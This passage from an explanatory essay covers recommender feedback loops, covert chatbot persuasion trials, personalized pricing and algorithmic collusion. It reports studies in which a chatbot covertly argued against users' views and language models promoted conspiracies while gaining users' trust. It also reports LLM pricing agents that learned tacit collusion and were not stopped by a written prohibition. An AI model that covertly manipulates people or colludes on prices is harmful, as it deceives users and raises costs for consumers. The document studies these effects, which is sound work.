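*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In the first two, people saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, watched a television programme and immediately rated it. The researchers had altered the displayed ratings, and people's own ratings moved towards them. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. The effect was weaker when people had reason to think the recommender unreliable, so they seem to have treated the rating partly as information about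 the programme.

A later paper by the same team, *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, found that randomly assigned star ratings also changed how much people would pay for songs. The first result is therefore less likely to be just a quirk of how people fill in rating scales.

Anchoring influences people's judgments, but it is quite different from the preference shaping in the simulations. A person who sees an inflated rating might rate a programme half a star higher tonight and still have the same taste in television next month. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also point out that a recommender usually can't inflate the ratings it displays. The experiments establish that people can be influenced, but not whether any recommender has learned to exploit this.

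### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Chatbots can change minds more directly, by arguing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, mainly because they could supply a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

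But people in such studies have agreed to talk about the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people haven't agreed to this. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks.

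One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
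|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift is not statistically significant, and the more sensitive measure of attitudes only barely is.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to it had seen a mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but by the end 40% had still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

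This explains only part of the gap. If the covert arguments affected only the 60% who encountered them, the average effect on those people was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 SD, which is still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is probably less convincing than a whole conversation, and the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 SD, and about 0.10 SD of that shift remained three weeks later.

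The trial is reassuring about chatbots that people use for ordinary tasks, but less so about feeds, because a feed can show content about the economy without the user mentioning it first. On X, seven weeks of ranking moved political attitudes by 0.12 SD. The chatbot also followed fixed instructions, whereas the systems in the simulations learned by trial and error what worked on each kind of user. A trained system might be more effective at changing people, or people might be hard to change.

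In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world and concludes that AI's success in persuasion studies has not carried over. People would probably have noticed open campaigns with large effects by now, but they might have missed small covert effects, since Velez and colleagues needed thousands of people and a control group to detect one.

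### Learning, persuasion and manipulation

A person can come to want something new through learning, persuasion or manipulation. If a woman listens to jazz for a month and begins to hear things she used to miss, she has learned to like it. If a friend tells her why she should try it and she agrees, he has persuaded her.

Persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, writes Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, while manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give a fuller account, based on four questions:

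- Incentive: would changing the person improve the system's score?
- Intent: does the system reliably act on that incentive, or did the change happen by chance?
- Covertness: is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change her?
- Harm: does the change leave her worse off?

They don't combine these into a final definition, but they think manipulation probably has to be covert. If someone knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't. Harm is less essential, because people can manipulate someone for her own good.

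"Intent" here doesn't imply that the software has a mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans capture much of the idea with a test of whether the system would have behaved differently if it couldn't change anyone. The test is easy to run in a simulation but hard on a real platform, because nobody can train a feed on people whom recommendations don't affect.

By these standards, the covert chatbot in the basic income trial was manipulative, although the intent came from the researchers. The polarizing recommender would also be manipulative if its users were real. The X experiment is harder to classify because it doesn't show that the system favoured certain posts in order to change anyone.

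True information can be used to manipulate people. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell him about real recent crashes, and a feed could frighten people about crime using only accurate reports.

Users also won't necessarily complain about being influenced. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could shift beliefs substantially in both directions. People whose model promoted the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model argued against the conspiracy. Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the effect.

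Covertness alone is too broad a test for recommenders. Almost nobody knows why an app picked a particular video, so everything it does is covert by a loose standard. Some people also want a system to change them. A student who uses a maths app hopes it will change her beliefs about maths, and she doesn't need to know how it orders the exercises.

### When is shaping objectionable?

Economists argued about this long before recommender systems existed. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith claimed that producers increasingly use advertising and salesmanship to create the wants they satisfy. He concluded that satisfying such wants is poor evidence that production makes people better off. If a company first has to persuade people to want its cereal, their eagerness to buy it doesn't show that they lacked anything before.

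Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that this doesn't follow. Very few wants are innate, perhaps only those for food, shelter and sex. People learn nearly all the others, including the desire for music and literature, from those around them. Nobody would have felt a need for a particular novel if its author hadn't written it, but that doesn't make the novel worthless. Hayek also denied that any one producer determines what people want, because each is only one influence among many and consumers can choose between producers.

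Hayek is right that where a want came from doesn't settle whether satisfying it is worthwhile. If it did, a music app that introduced someone to jazz would have done her no good. But his reply is a weaker defense of the metrics, because Galbraith's point about evidence still applies to a feed that changes tastes. We can't tell from the extra 25 clicks in the gossip example whether the woman is better off.

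Whether Hayek's claim about competing influences holds for a feed is an empirical question. An advertiser in 1961 showed everyone the same poster and waited months for sales figures. A feed can choose much of what a person sees in a day, record her reaction to each item and adjust. That gives it a better chance of shaping what she wants than any advertiser had. But her friends, her job and other apps also influence her, and the basic income trial suggests that such influences can easily outweigh a hidden one.

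The method and the reason for the change therefore matter more than whether a company caused it. Shaping is easiest to defend when the user knows about it, could refuse it, and would approve of it both beforehand and afterwards. A language app usually meets these conditions. Approval afterwards isn't enough alone, since Bob would give it too, and approval beforehand could have trapped the unhappy poet. Shaping is most objectionable when a system changes someone's tastes without her knowledge, because the new ones are easier to serve, whether or not they are good for her.

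Companies could find out some of this by asking users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta might ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, consider their answers when ranking posts, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. They acknowledge that a platform would have a conflict of interest, since some users would ask to spend less time on it.

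## What happens when a recommender learns from behaviour it has influenced?

A recommender can form a false picture of what people like even if it never changes anyone's tastes. It learns from clicks and plays, but people can only click on what they see, and the recommender chooses much of that. If an app shows a song often, the song gets many plays. The next model trained on those plays predicts that people like the song and shows it even more. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from.

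### Two equally good songs

Suppose a service has only two songs, A and B, which are equally good and start with one play each. Each new play goes to a song with probability equal to its share of the plays so far. (Mathematicians call this Pólya's urn.)

The first new play is a coin toss. If A gets it, A has two of the three plays, so it gets the next one with probability 2/3. After two new plays there are three possible results:

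- A got both: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- B got both: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- They got one each: 1/3

After 100 new plays, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is still equally likely. In the long run, A's share of the plays settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A and B therefore each have a 25% chance of ending up with more than 75% of the plays. This means that in half of all runs, one song gets more than 75% of the plays even though the two are equally good.

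Early luck mostly determines the result. The song that gets the first new play finishes ahead in three runs out of four, whereas after 1,000 plays a single play moves the share by less than 0.1 percentage points. By then the shares are steady and the company has plenty of data, so the result looks like a reliable measurement of taste, even though a second run could easily give the opposite result.

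If each song starts with ten plays instead of one, the chance that either ends with more than 75% of the plays falls from 50% to about 2%. A service can therefore prevent most of the problem by giving every new song a fair trial.

Real recommenders can do better than this, because listeners skip songs they dislike and a model can also use information about the music itself. But many systems do worse by putting the highest-scoring item first, which concentrates plays more than sharing them out in proportion would. A system that always played the current leader would give every later play to the song that won the first coin toss.

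### What the simulations predict

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user picked one based on a slightly inaccurate estimate of its value and its place in the recommender's list. The study compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that had perfect information about what each user would enjoy.

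Some overlap in what similar users choose is good. For example, two fans of the same band should probably both hear its new album. So Chaney and colleagues used an ideal recommender as a baseline and measured how much similar users' choices overlapped beyond what it would produce.

Recommenders trained only once made users' choices slightly too alike, but the effect later faded. When the recommenders were retrained after every round, the excess overlap kept growing under all four common recommenders, without a matching gain in the value users got from the items. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

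The model in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also lets the user's tastes change. A click on an item can raise the user's interest in it, and seeing it without clicking can lower that interest. In a simulation with one user and 100 items, shown five at a time, every system except a random one quickly narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to five items. Systems with perfect information narrowed fastest, so in this model better predictions make the problem worse.

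But Jiang and colleagues built a tendency toward extremes into their simulated user. The user's interests become extreme even if the system picks items at random, only more slowly. The simulation is therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how narrow real people's interests will become. The remedies that worked best in the simulation were continuous random exploration and a supply of new items that keeps growing.

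### Exploring, and correcting for exposure

Exploration means showing some items to learn about them, even though the model predicts that others will do better. In the two-song example, suppose a coin toss decides one play in ten and the other nine follow the shares as before. The random plays favour neither song, so a lopsided share drifts back towards one half and always gets there in the long run.

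The long run is very long, though. If a fraction ε (epsilon) of plays is random, the average distance from one half shrinks in proportion to

n^(−ε)

where n is the number of plays. With ε = 0.1, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many plays. A song with 75% of the first 1,000 plays would still have about 62.5%, on average, after a million. Exploring early is far cheaper than trying to undo a lead later. A little exploration can even backfire, because in Jiang and colleagues' simulation a small amount of noise helped a perfectly informed system stumble on items that drew the user in faster. Larger amounts slowed the narrowing.

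A company can also correct its data for exposure. Suppose an app shows song A 900 times and gets 90 plays, and shows song B 100 times and gets 10. The play counts make A look nine times as popular, but people played each song 10% of the time they saw it. Engineers can fix this by dividing each play by the probability that the app showed that song:

- A: 90 / 0.9 = 100
- B: 10 / 0.1 = 100

In preliminary tests, Chaney and colleagues found that this kind of weighting could make users both less alike and better off. The correction works only if the company has logged how likely it was to show each item. It is also noisy for rarely shown items, since chance would typically move B's corrected total by about 30 and A's by about 10. It can't help with songs the app never showed, because they have no plays to weight.

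### Eight histories of the same songs

Weights also can't correct for listeners copying each other. To measure how much this copying matters, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market several times, which no real service can do, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

The researchers let 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers split the rest at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

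In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose without seeing the counts. A song's success also varied more between worlds than it would have by chance between groups of independent listeners. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that used a very simple recommender, a list of the songs ordered from most to least downloaded.

Unlike the two songs in Pólya's urn, these songs differed in quality, which Salganik and colleagues measured by popularity among the independent listeners. The best songs seldom flopped and the worst seldom became hits, but a song in between could finish at almost any rank. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment, with 12,207 participants, that showed people an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inverted ranking did not come true for the market as a whole.

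A feedback loop can make mediocre songs popular, but it is less likely to keep a very good song from becoming popular. The experiment doesn't test a personalised recommender, which could send different people to different songs instead of sending everyone to the same hit.

### What happened on Spotify and Netflix

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 test of personalisation on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Half of them saw ten podcasts that a model had chosen using their music listening and demographic details. The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

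Personalisation raised podcast streams by 29%, almost entirely because more people tried a podcast. Among podcast listeners, each person listened to a narrower range of categories (11.5% lower on a standard measure of diversity), but listeners differed from each other 6% more. Plays also spread more evenly across podcasts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all podcasts get equal plays and approaches 1 when one podcast gets them all, fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

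Chaney and colleagues' simulated users became too similar to each other, whereas Spotify's listeners became less similar. However, Spotify didn't update the recommendations during the two-week test, so the experiment measured the effect of one round of personalisation, not the feedback loop. The effects faded quickly afterwards, perhaps partly because the app then showed far fewer podcasts on its home screen. Holtz and colleagues also cite an experiment with the reverse result, in which a recommender made total consumption less diverse without narrowing individuals' choices. The effect on diversity seems to depend on both the algorithm and how diversity is measured.

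Netflix ran a much larger test, covering 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the treatment group received every improvement Netflix released during the period. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) sorted titles by popularity into superstars (the top 5%), a middle tail (the next 45%) and a long tail (the bottom half).

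The updated recommender shifted both recommendations and viewing from the superstars to the middle tail. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each title's share and adding the squares. With two titles, an even split gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a 75–25 split gives 0.625.

| Measure | Change compared with the frozen recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
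| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |

The proposed explanation starts from popularity bias, recommenders' tendency to fall back on popular items because they have the most data on those items. An improved algorithm can work out who would like a moderately popular film from fewer viewings, so it falls back on the most popular films less often. The least popular titles gained almost nothing, since even the better system had too little data on them.

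This result counts against the claim that recommenders inevitably concentrate consumption. It also counts against Jiang and colleagues' prediction about accuracy, because a better recommender led people to watch slightly more titles, not fewer. All the researchers worked for Netflix, but a result this size in 8.5 million accounts is unlikely to be chance, and none of the updates aimed to promote less popular titles.

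The baseline, though, was Netflix's recommender from two months earlier, which had already been developed for two decades. The experiment therefore can't show whether viewing is more concentrated than it would be without recommendations, or under a system that corrected fully for exposure. The central claim from the simulations is that repeatedly training a system on its own data makes people behave more alike than their tastes warrant. That could still be true, because neither company's experiment compared training on such data with training on data free of the recommender's influence.

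### A reminder to go to sleep

A third company experiment shows the loop more directly. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. The boost stopped for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

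Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, followed 200,000 users, half of them in a treatment group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group's use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75%, and its total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

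Luo and colleagues think the campaign worked as forced exploration. The recommender had rarely shown some people celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that these people would like them, and showing them so rarely kept it from collecting more. The reminders supplied that evidence. After the boost ended, the recommender still gave these users a different mix of videos. Games' share of recommendations rose about 4%, and books' share fell about 2%. The categories that gained were generally those that celebrity fans had already tended to see.

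The increase in use is hard to attribute to chance. The campaign-week standard errors are too small because they treat a person's days as independent. But even if all eight days carried the same information, the errors would grow only by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and both increases would still be well above the corrected errors.

The cause of the increase is less certain than the increase itself. If the boost affected people only through the reminders, seeing a reminder because of the boost nearly doubled a person's late-night use, a surprisingly large effect for a clip of under thirty seconds. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within categories, but they can't fully rule out that the celebrities made the platform more appealing. They also report that feeds changed most for people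 who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

If they are right, exploration corrected the recommender's mistaken picture of its users, as Chaney and Jiang would want, but the platform used the better picture to keep people up at night.

### Who loses

In the two-song example, listeners lose nothing whichever song becomes the hit, because the songs are equally good. The loop is also fairly harmless when items go out of date quickly, because a news story with an undeserved lead is gone by the next day.

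But the split matters to the musicians. If a service pays $10,000 in total for plays of the two songs, each musician can expect $5,000 on average, but half the time one of them gets less than $2,500 for work of the same quality. This might even out over a career. A musician who releases 100 songs, each with a fresh start against an equal rival, would usually end up with between 47% and 53% of the plays. But if the recommender uses an artist's earlier popularity to rank her next song, bad luck with the first song also hurts the second.

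Listeners lose out when the better of two items has an unlucky start. They may also lose later if producers respond to the distorted figures. Chaney and colleagues note that companies such as Netflix and Amazon use data on customers' behaviour to decide what to make, so a film that was never recommended could count as evidence against making similar films. The feedback loop is even more serious where the data lead to arrests, as when police patrol the places where earlier patrols recorded crime.

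### Why an A/B test can miss the loop

An A/B test that counts plays would not detect the problem in the two-song example, because total plays are the same whichever song wins. In a test that counts time in the app, the sleep reminders would have looked like a success.

A subtler problem arises when both versions of a recommender in an A/B test learn from the same pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Suppose a new version recommends more unfamiliar songs. It loses one click per hundred recommendations because some of those songs are bad, but it also finds good songs that add three clicks per hundred for any system that has data on them. If the company switched everyone to the new version, it would gain two clicks per hundred.

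In the test, however, the old version also trains on the new version's discoveries, so both versions gain three clicks, but only the new one loses a click by exploring. The company sees that exploring loses one click per hundred and drops it, although it would have made the service better. Similarly, a version that explores too little can look good in a test because it learns from the other version's exploration.

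Training each version only on its own users' data helps isolate the two, but models perform worse with less data. If only 10% of users have the new version, its performance drops much more than the old one's. Splitting the songs between the versions as well isolates them further, but leaves each with a smaller catalogue. Brennan and colleagues also consider assigning whole groups of similar users to one version, so that most of the data relevant to a person comes from people using the same version.

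They found signs of the bias in a test on a large global recommender that boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with the promoted content was higher where users had watched much the same content as users in the boosted countries, which suggests that the control group had received part of the treatment. Luo and colleagues warn that the same thing may have happened in the sleep experiment. If so, the reminders kept people up even more than the results show.

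## What is at stake when AI sets prices and sells?

A shop's effects on people are easier to count than a feed's, because a shop takes their money while a feed mostly takes up their time. Some of the shop's effects are good.

A shop can rank its products to suit the customer or to suit itself. Suppose a shopper has a 4% chance of buying lamp A, which earns the shop a $40 profit, and a 3% chance of buying lamp B, which earns it $60. Showing her lamp A earns the shop $1.60 on average, and showing her lamp B earns it $1.80. A shop that maximizes immediate profit will put B first, even though she is more likely to buy A.

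Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, examined how a large online retailer handles this conflict. In a randomized experiment, customers who got personalized rankings searched more and bought more than those who saw a standard list of bestsellers. The researchers then fitted a model of how people search to infer what the retailer's ranking was optimizing. The ranking put some weight on profit, but personalization still substantially raised consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they paid.

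Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may have a reason to serve customers well because they want repeat business. A purchase is also better evidence of what someone wants than a click, since the buyer has to pay. But the study compared personalized rankings with a bestseller list, so it doesn't show how much better off customers would be with a personalized ranking that ignored profit.

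Generative AI can also increase sales. Columbia Business School describes randomized tests of seven uses at an online retailer, including search, product descriptions and a chatbot that answers customers' questions before they buy. Sales rose by up to 16.3% while prices stayed the same. The AI probably made it easier for many customers to find something they wanted, but the sales figures don't distinguish them from any customers the chatbot talked into buying.

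### When each customer gets a different price

A company can also use what it knows about a customer to choose her price. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2017) used a randomized pricing experiment at a large digital firm to estimate that more than 60% of customers would pay less under personalized prices than under a single price.

Customers can still lose overall even when most of them pay less. Suppose ten people buy something for $100. If the seller instead charges six of them $90 and the other four $130, the six save $60 in total and the four pay $120 more. But personalized prices can also bring in people who couldn't afford the single price, so customers as a whole may gain or lose. Many would call the result fair if the people paying more were richer, but software designed to find people who will accept a high price may also find those who have no car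 to reach another shop.

### How two algorithms can keep prices high

Sellers collude when they keep prices high together instead of competing. Antitrust authorities usually look for an agreement, such as messages between managers. But sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects a price cut to start a price war.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether software could learn this by itself. In the simulation, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. If each firm charges whatever is most profitable given the other's price, both end up at about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The table shows what the firms would earn in one period under the simulation's demand formula.

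| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Firm 1 cuts to 1.66, firm 2 stays at 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Firm 1 can gain a little less than 0.08 by cutting its price from the monopoly level for one period. If the cut leads to even one period at the competitive price, the firm loses more than 0.11, so a firm that expects this outcome should not cut its price.

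Each firm in the simulation used Q-learning, the method behind the simulated recommender that polarized its users. The program could choose from 15 prices, and it kept an estimate of how good each one was after every possible pair of prices in the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375 estimates. After each period, it moved one estimate towards

profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period

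At first the programs picked prices at random, and over time they increasingly picked whichever had the highest estimate. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

Across the settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition. High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54, however large the first cut had been. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The firm that made the forced cut ended up worse off more than 95% of the time.

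When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a cut, profits fell close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that the threat of a price war had kept prices high. Adding competitors lowered profits, but four firms still captured 56% of the extra profit.

### Would this happen in a real market?

At one typical setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to learn, which is about 97 years if a firm changes its price every hour. Prices started to rise well before the programs finished learning. Firms can also train software in advance, but this helps less than it does in chess. When the researchers paired trained programs with new opponents, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% before recovering, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating.

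In *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel object more broadly that the competitors in such simulations all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, although a firm could do better with another pricing rule. They say that so much synchronization suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to achieve it. In their view, competition agencies don't yet have reason to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, except when firms use them to carry out an agreement or program them to collude.

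Newer methods have weakened the objection about time. The algorithm in Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) learns about neighbouring prices together instead of one at a time, and could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. But only 36% of the simulations produced punishments strong enough to make a price cut unprofitable. The market was also as simple as the earlier one, with two identical firms, steady demand and no new competitors. When Calvano and colleagues let a firm enter and leave their market at random, the extra profit fell below 60% and price cuts were often profitable.

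### Petrol stations in Germany

Germany requires petrol stations to report every price change to a public database in real time. Drivers can use it to find the cheapest petrol, and pricing software can use it to track nearby competitors' prices. Software that sets petrol prices with AI became widely available in Germany in 2017.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how adopting pricing software affected gas stations' margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price. Two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), report the main figures in a paper with the same title. Adoption raised a station's margin by about 15% on average, but the increase came from stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted the software and didn't rise if only some did.

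This pattern fits collusion better than the obvious alternatives. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations that had no rivals or whose rivals hadn't bought the same kind of tool. In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, which would make sense if the programs had to learn. By then, stations had become quicker to match a rival's price cut, but not a price increase.

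The main weakness is that the researchers didn't know which stations had the software and had to infer it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day and faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks, which was true of about 20%. The earlier draft used three measures and counted about 30% as adopters.

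Stations that buy software may also differ from the rest, for instance by having better managers, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how common adoption was across its brand. This works if a brand's decision affects a station's margin only through the software. If a brand bought the software and told its stations to stop undercutting in the same year, the software's estimated effect would wrongly include the effect of that instruction. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software company.

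In the earlier draft, prices rose by about four cents a litre in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing software. That adds €2 to a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would notice, but €40 million to a billion litres. This kind of collusion therefore fits the low-stakes definition badly, even though each sale is small. A driver can't see the price that competition would have produced, so she has no visible reason to complain. The increase counts as a success under the seller's objective. Buying elsewhere, the usual protection, helps little if the other seller's software has already matched the price.

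### Language models that set prices

A business can now ask a language model for a price without training a model itself. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, China's largest second-hand shopping platform, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. The researchers put two copies of GPT-4 in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, the models received past prices and their own sales, wrote themselves a short plan and set a price. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

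Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, which is less than two weeks at one price an hour. Small changes in the wording of the instructions also affected prices and profits. One version repeated that profit was the goal and warned against undermining it, while another stated that lower prices usually bring more sales. The first version led to markedly higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's, although models given that version still answered correctly when asked whether lower prices bring more sales.

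Fish and colleagues then rewound the simulation and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model set substantially higher prices than it had with its own plan, so the written plans influence what the models charge. They report similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

Both firms in the main experiment used the same model, so den Boer and colleagues' criticism about identical algorithms applies here too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this by putting four cheap models from different companies into four-firm markets, in eleven combinations.

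| All four firms use | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

In the last row, GPT-5 nano's prices drifted above the monopoly level, so high that the firms lost sales and earned less. Buyers did worse than they would have under a perfect cartel. A regulator who looked only at profits might conclude that this market was competitive, but GPT-5 nano didn't compete harder than the others.

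Mixing the models didn't reduce collusion on average, although a market with one firm per model was less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini usually raised the price. It also earned the least of the three models that colluded, because the others charged a few cents less and took its customers. A law that punishes whoever raises the price first might therefore miss the firms that gain most.

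Telling the models not to collude may not be enough either. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an outside enforcement system reduced collusion but a written prohibition did not.

These are small experiments in an artificial market, and Lee set the models' reasoning to the lowest level. But they considerably weaken the objection about time. A chatbot that a shopkeeper uses to set prices may already have learned how cartels work from its training text, rather than needing years to learn it.

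### Rents and groceries

Calling commerce low-stakes makes less sense for rent and food, because people can't put them off for long the way they can put off buying a lamp that costs too much.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants accused it of helping landlords avoid competition by pooling private data from rival buildings, such as the rents in signed leases, and the US Justice Department did the same in August 2024. By mid-2023 there were more than 20 lawsuits, according to Clark and Ershov. They compare such cases to a "hub-and-spoke" cartel, in which competitors never talk to each other but all deal with the same middleman. This mechanism differs from the one in the simulations, where each firm learned separately from public prices.

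The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that this kind of pricing cost tenants in homes priced with the software an average of $70 a month. The estimate comes from an economic model, not a court finding. RealPage has always denied wrongdoing, pointing out that landlords can reject its recommendations. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement, with no admission of liability, that would bar RealPage from using rivals' private data when recommending rents and from training its models on private data less than a year old. A month earlier, tenants' lawyers had announced settlements worth more than $141 million with landlords and managers, including Greystar, the largest in the country.

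The proposed federal settlement came three years after the first lawsuits in 2022. A tenant who spent her evenings at a second job to cover the overpriced rent in the meantime can't get that time back. Even financial compensation is hard to calculate, because it depends on what rents would have been without the software.

When a company runs an A/B test on prices, as the American grocery delivery company Instacart did, it charges some customers more than others for the same goods. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published an experiment in which more than 400 volunteers checked Instacart's prices for the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and for some the highest price was 23% above the lowest. Totals for the same basket differed by about 7% on average, or $14 on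 a $200 shop.

Instacart said that retailers ran the tests, and that it assigned prices at random without using personal data. If so, this wasn't personalized pricing. If the test prices averaged out at the normal price, shoppers as a group lost little during the test. The larger effect would come later, once retailers knew which price increases people would accept. Unlike a test of two rankings, which can show what customers like, a test of two prices for the same eggs mostly shows how much they will put up with paying. Instacart ended the price tests within two weeks of the report.

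The correction was very fast, and it depended on outsiders organising hundreds of people to compare the prices on their screens. No single shopper could have found the problem, because each saw only one price.

### What American laws cover

In November 2025, New York began requiring companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The notice doesn't include what other people pay, so a shopper learns that her price is personalized but not whether it is high. The requirement also wouldn't have covered Instacart's tests if the company assigned prices at random.

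New York has also banned landlords from using software to coordinate rents, and several cities, starting with San Francisco in 2024, have passed similar bans. A California law in force since January 2026 applies beyond housing. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids pressuring another business to adopt the prices an algorithm recommends.

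These laws fit RealPage better than they fit Lee's simulated market, in which nobody shares private data, conspires or puts pressure on anyone. Clark and Ershov note that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own doesn't break competition law in most countries, even if prices rise as a result. They suggest that regulators could test algorithms in simulated markets and flag the ones that respond to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. Calvano and colleagues make a similar suggestion. Software is easier to police than people in this respect, because regulators can rerun an algorithm to see what it would have done if a competitor had cut prices.

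American prosecutors may also reject ignorance as an excuse. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### AI agents that run shops

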